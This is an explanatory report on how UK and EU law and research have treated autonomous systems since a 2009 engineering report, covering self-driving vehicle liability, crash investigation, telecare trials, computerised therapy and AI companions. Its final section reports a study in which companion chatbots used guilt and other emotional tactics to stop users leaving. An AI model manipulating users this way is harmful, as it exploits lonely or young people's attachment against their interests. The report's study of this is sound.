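The 2024 Act avoids Matthias's problem with a legal fiction. A car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with a person at the controls, regardless of what that person might have been thinking. The government can then fine the company, order it to change its system or compensate people, or suspend the car's authorisation. It need not prove that anyone at the company could have foreseen what the car did, though a grieving family may still feel that nobody has taken the blame.

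McCarthy had asked how safe an autonomous system must be and who would certify it. Under the 2024 Act, the government's safety principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The careful-driver standard is stricter than matching the average driver. It is also harder to measure, because the crash statistics used in comparisons like Waymo's include careless drivers too. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which already approves new vehicles, will assess whether each vehicle can drive itself.

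### What is in force in December 2026

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, sets out which parts are in force and which depend on further regulations. The government intends to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027. It cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves the safety principles, which were still a draft in September, when the transport-technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

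| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act) | In force since 21 April 2021 |
| Offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts extend to software (2024 Act) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services (2024 Act) | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Ban on marketing a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it (2024 Act) | Starts on 7 January 2027 |
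| Authorised company, user's immunity, licensed operator and incident inspectors (2024 Act) | Not in force |

In the meantime, driverless pilot schemes depend on the 2018 Act and on conditions the government attaches to each one. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the guidance for applicants, requires operators to have insurance under which the insurer must pay first. Operators must also report safety-related events, including collisions and traffic infractions, and give initial notice of the most urgent within 24 hours.

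### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg while the man in the driving seat is reading. Her losses come to £100,000, and she is a quarter to blame because she stepped out without looking.

In 2009, the woman harmed by the car would have had to show that somebody was careless or that the car was defective. Carelessness would have been easy to show, because the law expected a driver to watch the road, and the driver's insurer would have paid her £75,000. If the car had been empty, she would probably have had to sue the manufacturer and prove a fault in software that it understood far better than she did. If the software had developed the fault through learning after the car left the factory, the manufacturer could have argued that nobody could have discovered the defect, and she might have received nothing.

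If a self-driving car on the government's list causes a pedestrian £75,000 of harm, she can claim that sum from the car's insurer under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, whether or not anyone was in the driving seat. She has to prove only that the car was driving itself and caused her injury. If a faulty update made the car fail to detect pedestrians, the insurer can try to recover the £75,000 from the manufacturer.

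Once the rest of the 2024 Act is in force, the man will not commit a driving offence by letting an authorised car drive while he reads. If the car goes through a red light, the government will be able to penalise the authorised company. When nobody is in the driving seat, the operator could also face a penalty if it has failed to meet its own duties.

None of this would help a pedestrian hit by one of the cars that Uber and Wayve now run in London. The car is not "driving itself" under the 2018 Act because its licensed driver has to monitor it, so the pedestrian's claim would be much the same as in 2009.

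### Crash records, blame and privacy

McCarthy observed in the Academy's report that even fatal road accidents received only cursory investigation compared with air and rail accidents. She expected autonomous systems to record their use in detail, and asked what would happen if most crashes that insurers classed as accidental could be "reliably blame-assigned".

The 2024 Act provides for inspectors like those who already investigate air, rail and marine accidents. They will be able to enter premises, seize equipment and interview witnesses before the police do. Their purpose is to find causes and reduce future harm. They may not give an opinion on blame, but they may report facts from which others could infer it. The government may also make companies share data with regulators and insurers, who need to know who was at fault. It has not yet decided whether courts may use the inspectors' reports.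 Allowing this could make witnesses less willing to talk.

*Clearing the road ahead*, a briefing by the law firm DWF, explains that insurers need time-stamped data showing whether the car was driving itself at the time of the incident. This is the most important record for them, because without it they may be unable to tell whether the 2018 Act applies.

More detailed records can make the sequence of events clear, but people still have to judge how much of the fault belongs to each party. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, used the car's data to establish that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. The board also found that a phone had distracted the safety driver. It gave the driver's inattention as the probable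 cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The company that runs the car also controls the records at first. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal safety regulator. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. The 2024 Act will make it a crime for a British company to withhold safety information or give false information.

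McCarthy also worried about records of where people had driven. Under the 2024 Act, rules that make companies share data must state the purpose, and it will be an offence for a recipient to disclose the data or use it for something else without legal authority. But the transport secretary can authorise further uses by regulation, so the protection depends heavily on rules that do not yet exist. These provisions do not cover how a company uses data it collects for itself, which falls under general data protection law. Robotaxis carry cameras, so this also affects pedestrians who never chose to ride in one.

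### Machines other than vehicles

Britain has no similar scheme that makes an insurer pay first when another kind of autonomous machine hurts someone. The injured person must generally prove negligence or rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI that considered harm for which nobody might be liable. It mentioned giving some AI systems legal personality as a possibility but did not recommend it. McCarthy had asked in 2009 whether people should treat autonomous systems as "robotic people" who could be blamed. A machine that someone could sue would still need money or insurance to pay, so victims might gain little more than they would from a rule like the one for cars. The Commission has also taken on a review of product liability.

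The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules address much of McCarthy's problem with the surgical robot, at least for compensation. They do not bind British courts, but British companies that sell in the EU will have to take them into account.

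The Academy returned to the safety of autonomous machines in August 2020, through the National Engineering Policy Centre. Nick Jennings, who chaired the centre's working group on autonomous systems, said in the Academy's announcement that "we have generally worked out how to automate processes safely". He said the new challenge came from handing over complex decisions. The group planned to examine the obstacles to safe and ethical use in each sector separately. That is sensible for certification, because testing a machine as sold is less useful if the machine keeps changing, and some sectors can forbid such changes more easily than others.

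Surgical robots have become autonomous more slowly than McCarthy expected. She wrote that European trials would begin in 2010 on a system in which the surgeon chose the target and the machine chose the route to it. Surgeons still control the movements of the robots now common in operating theatres. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on videos of surgeons had carried out one stage of gallbladder removal on eight sets of pig organs, without a person guiding its movements. The organs came from dead animals, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or breathing.

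If a hospital in England used such a robot on a patient and it injured her, she could claim against the hospital for careless treatment or against the manufacturer for a defective product. If the hospital had been careful and she could not prove a defect, she might receive nothing. A pedestrian hit by a listed driverless car, by contrast, would not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

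## Monitored homes and artificial companions: the warnings and what happened

The Academy expected monitored homes and artificial companions to reach people long before driverless cars. With these technologies, it worried less about injury than about loneliness, privacy and deception. Trials of telecare, which uses sensors and alarms in the home to call for help, have since failed to show most of the benefits the Academy hoped for. The artificial companions that have become popular are chatbots, and many of their users are teenagers.

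### What the Academy expected

In the Royal Academy of Engineering's report, McCarthy described a home that would follow an older or ill person's movements and track the food and medicine they took from the fridge. It would learn the person's habits and send an alert if they had not got out of bed, or had fallen and were not moving. Other equipment would send readings such as blood pressure to health workers. The artificial companions she listed were therapists, social "or even sexual" companions, and robot babysitters, which had already amused children in Japanese shopping centres while their parents shopped.

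She expected monitored people to feel less of a burden, travel to fewer appointments and no longer lie for hours or days after a fall. But family, neighbours and health workers might visit them less often. On the other hand, somebody who could stay in their own neighbourhood might be less lonely.

Nobody had settled whether the person, the doctor or the company running the equipment should control the data. One corporation might keep control of the technology and neglect the ethics. "Tricks" could make a machine seem to have feelings, and vulnerable people might take it for a human being, especially if it spoke in a familiar voice. People with impaired cognition might not understand what they were agreeing to, or might feel unable to refuse a doctor. Programmers might build their own assumptions about users into the equipment and so settle ethical questions without noticing.

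McCarthy complained that there had been very little debate about this. She did not mention that the Department of Health had set up a large test of the technology in 2006, the Whole System Demonstrator, which was recruiting patients while she wrote.

### The trials of telehealth and telecare

The Demonstrator ran in Cornwall, Kent and Newham in east London. It tested telecare and telehealth on separate groups of people. In telehealth, patients send readings from home to health workers.

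*Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) reports the telehealth trial, which followed 3,230 people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned whole general practices to telehealth or usual care. Telehealth patients measured their blood sugar, blood oxygen or weight up to five days a week, and nurses at a monitoring centre responded to the results. After a year, 4.6 per cent of telehealth patients had died, compared with 8.3 per cent of usual-care patients, and the telehealth patients' odds of going into hospital were 18 per cent lower.

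The difference in deaths is remarkable, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' recorded health. But the pattern of emergency admissions gives some reason for doubt. The gap in admissions was widest at the start of the trial, when they rose sharply among the patients without telehealth. The equipment can hardly have caused that rise, since those patients did not have it, and the researchers acknowledged that the way the project recruited patients could have affected the result. Later evidence on admissions is mixed. *Clinical outcomes of digital sensor alerting systems in remote monitoring*, a review, found a 9.6 per cent fall on one measure pooled from six studies, but no change on another, also pooled from six studies.

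Telecare did worse. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reported on 2,600 people with social care needs, whose average age was 75. Those in the telecare group received a base unit, a pendant alarm and up to 27 other devices, such as bed sensors and fall detectors.

| Outcome after 12 months | Telecare | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
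| Went into hospital | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Moved permanently into a care home | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Died | 8.7% | 8.9% |

The differences in care-home moves and deaths were not statistically significant. The difference in hospital admissions was significant under one method of adjustment but not another. The trial recruited fewer people than planned, but its results still rule out the 17.5 per cent relative reduction in admissions it was designed to detect.

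The trial tested the effect of extra equipment, because people in the comparison group could already have pendant alarms and smoke detectors. It was also a poor test of quick help after a fall, because only 23 per cent of the telecare group had fall detectors and the researchers counted hospital admissions for falls, not how long anyone had lain on the floor. Hirani, Beynon and colleagues surveyed 1,189 of the participants for *The effect of telecare on the quality of life and psychological well-being* and concluded that telecare might slightly slow the decline in users' mental well-being but was unlikely to transform their lives.

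*The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reported the ATTILA trial, which randomly gave 495 people with dementia either a full set of devices or only basic alarms and detectors. During the trial, 200 of them moved into care. The rate was 16 per cent lower in the group with the full set, after adjusting for the fact that this group was less impaired at the start, but chance could easily explain the difference.

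The two groups differed in their reasons for moving, although the numbers are small. Five people in the full group moved because of wandering, against 13 in the basic group, but 12 moved because of worries about safety at home, against four. Howard and colleagues suggested that the equipment may make people more aware of dangers and so end independent living sooner. If so, a device that a family buys to keep someone at home could give them reason to move that person out. People in the full group also rated their quality of life lower, but many did not answer that questionnaire. Their carers were no less burdened, anxious or depressed after six months, according to *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well-being*.

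Staff often failed to match the devices to the needs they had assessed. ATTILA therefore tested telecare as English councils provided it. Better-chosen equipment might have had a greater effect.

### How many homes learn

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* estimates that 2 million people in the UK use telecare. Few of them can be living in the kind of home McCarthy described. *DIALOGUE* (2025), a research project on technology in social care, sorts the equipment into four generations: pendant alarms; remote sensors; consumer devices such as smart speakers; and artificial intelligence and social robots. Services still rely largely on remote sensors. A sensor that raises an alarm whenever a bed is empty at a set hour is an automatic system in the Academy's terms, because it does not learn.

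Official figures do not separate simple equipment from more sophisticated equipment. Public Health Scotland's *Technology enabled care* (2026) reports that an estimated 125,685 people in Scotland had a council-funded alarm or telecare in 2024/25, and more than a third of them were 85 or over. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), 43 per cent of 1,085 English care providers said they used monitoring equipment with sensors. But the survey was voluntary, a third of respondents ran residential services, and any fall-prevention device could count.

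*Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match to McCarthy's home. It covers three English councils, which are given invented names. The councils put sensors on doors, fridges, beds and electrical sockets, and software looked for changes in a person's routine. One council had about 100 people using the system at a time, another had more than 600 devices in use, and the third was running a pilot for 60. Wherton and colleagues concluded that this kind of care had not become mainstream. McCarthy wrote in 2009 that the technology for smart homes was "already here", but in council care, homes that learn have spread more slowly than robotaxis.

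Some of the difficulty arises because the system needs time to learn a person's routine. One council first offered the sensors to people leaving hospital, for six weeks at a time. It could not install them quickly enough to record what was normal for each person, so it turned to longer-term monitoring and assessments of need. Staff and families thought the sensors improved safety and gave relatives peace of mind. The researchers found only limited evidence of these benefits and could not obtain the data to tell whether the sensors saved money.

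Older equipment depends on the telephone line, a more basic weakness that McCarthy did not consider. Phone companies are due to finish replacing analogue lines by January 2027, and some telecare alarms may not work reliably on the digital ones.

### Visits, data and consent

The telecare trial offers some evidence on isolation. People with telecare received paid care at home in an average of 15.4 weeks of the year, the same as people without it, and they saw their GPs about as often. Councils do not seem to have withdrawn care because people had sensors. But Steventon and colleagues counted weeks of care rather than hours, so they could not have detected shorter visits.

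They also did not count visits from family and friends, although the worry was mainly about these visits. In 2009 the commentary *Keeping the On/Off Switch* imagined a relative with no time to see Nan, who "has her robot" for company. Testing this would require recording how often relatives visited before and after the equipment arrived, and comparing them with relatives of people who had none. ATTILA's results give little support to the opposite hope, that telecare would prevent loneliness by keeping people at home for longer.

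McCarthy's warning about data has held up better, although she exaggerated the gap in the law. The Data Protection Act 1998 already restricted the use of health records when she was writing. Councils still lack a workable arrangement for sharing data. When Wherton and colleagues asked for information about people with sensors, they found it scattered among councils, health bodies and technology companies, with uncertainty over consent and confidentiality. At one site the technology companies had not kept full records of the devices they supplied.

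No single corporation controls telecare in Britain, but some buyers depend heavily on one supplier. The three areas in the telecare trial each chose their own system, and all three used base units made by Tunstall. In one council studied by Wherton and colleagues, a single company supplied and installed all the care technology and monitored urgent alerts.

For a time, Amazon looked like a possible challenger. *The Alexafication of Adult Social Care* describes English councils' interest in replacing traditional telecare with voice assistants. It also describes Amazon's stand at a British trade conference in 2018, where the company showed no particular product. Amazon released Alexa Care Hub in 2020, and a paid American successor, Alexa Together, closed in 2024. McCarthy feared that a company would hold on to the technology and behave badly, but a company that loses interest can also leave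 vulnerable users without a service they rely on.

Wherton and colleagues interviewed 16 relatives and other unpaid carers but only three people who lived with the sensors, mainly because the others lacked the capacity to consent to an hour-long telephone interview. People who could not agree to an interview may well have been unable to consent to sensors on the bed and the fridge. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows others to decide in such a person's best interests, so the monitoring can be lawful. But many of the people being monitored never chose it, which is what McCarthy warned about.

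McCarthy's fear that programmers would make the ethical decisions is harder to check. Somebody has to decide how much a person's routine must change before the system alerts a relative, and some of the councils' systems let staff adjust such settings. In ATTILA, the visible mistakes came later, when staff chose which devices to install. McCarthy's remedy was to ask older people what they wanted. In 2024, *DIALOGUE* asked 18 users of social care, who gave priority to clear information, safety, trust and cost. Wherton and colleagues found that earlier researchers studying learning sensors had mostly consulted managers and suppliers.

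### Artificial therapists

McCarthy's example of an artificial therapist was a program she called "Beat the Blues". She wrote that NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, had approved it, and that it responded to a user's answers as a therapist would.

The program was Beating the Blues, and she made it sound cleverer than it was. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) describes an introductory video and eight sessions of about 50 minutes, with no individual feedback. Cognitive behaviour therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and the program was more like a course in it than a counsellor. Official appraisers supported it only cautiously in 2006 and asked for an independent evaluation.

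Gilbody and colleagues carried out that evaluation, the REEACT trial, and began recruiting the month the Academy published its report. They randomly assigned 691 adults with symptoms of depression to usual care from a GP, or to the same care plus either Beating the Blues or a free program called MoodGYM. After four months, 50 per cent of the Beating the Blues group and 49 per cent of the MoodGYM group were still depressed, compared with 44 per cent of those who had only usual care. Neither program produced a significant benefit at that point.

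Most participants hardly used the programs. The typical participant completed two of the eight sessions of Beating the Blues, despite weekly telephone calls to encourage them. REEACT is therefore good evidence that offering such a program achieves little, but weaker evidence about whether it helps the few who finish it. Nearly a fifth of the comparison group also tried computerised therapy, which would have made any difference between the groups harder to detect. Still, earlier trials run by the programs' developers had found that both worked, and the benefit disappeared when independent researchers tested them in ordinary practice.

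That history matters for chatbots built on large language models, which do respond to what a user writes. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of one such chatbot, Therabot, in 210 American adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The treatment lasted four weeks. Eight weeks after it began, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression, significantly more than among people on a waiting list. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average, so it seems to have overcome the boredom that undermined Beating the Blues. But its developers ran the trial, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger. It is also easier to do better than a waiting list than to do better than GP care, which Beating the Blues failed to improve on and against which Therabot has not yet been tested.

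### Who uses artificial companions

McCarthy wrote about companions mainly as a help for isolated people, and asked whether an older person would find one better or worse than a pet. She included programs as well as robots, but did not foresee how young many users would be. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity concerned with children and technology, 72 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, and about half used one regularly.

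Robots have remained a smaller business. The best known in dementia care is PARO, a furry mechanical seal. In 2017 Moyle and colleagues reported a trial in which 415 residents of Australian care homes received PARO, the same seal with its robotics switched off, or usual care. PARO improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care. Its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents engaged with it more, so much of the comfort seems to have come from having something soft to hold.

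Studies of chatbots and loneliness have reached different results, partly because they measure different things. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that a conversation with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person. Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. A companion could also cheer someone up for an evening and still take the place of friends over months, which a four-week study is too short to detect.

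### Deception and the regulators

The warning about "tricks" has proved accurate. In a separate 2025 study, De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app responded with an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. McCarthy expected people to mistake a machine for a person, but these apps can influence users who know they are talking to software.

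Regulators have begun to deal with both problems. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban closely fits McCarthy's concern, but proving that a chatbot distorted someone's behaviour will be difficult. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

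California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for users who talk of suicide, and must remind users they know are children to take breaks. New York requires operators to remind users of any age, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. These notices help people who mistake the program for a person, but they do less for a lonely person who has grown attached to it anyway, and someone with dementia may forget them within minutes.
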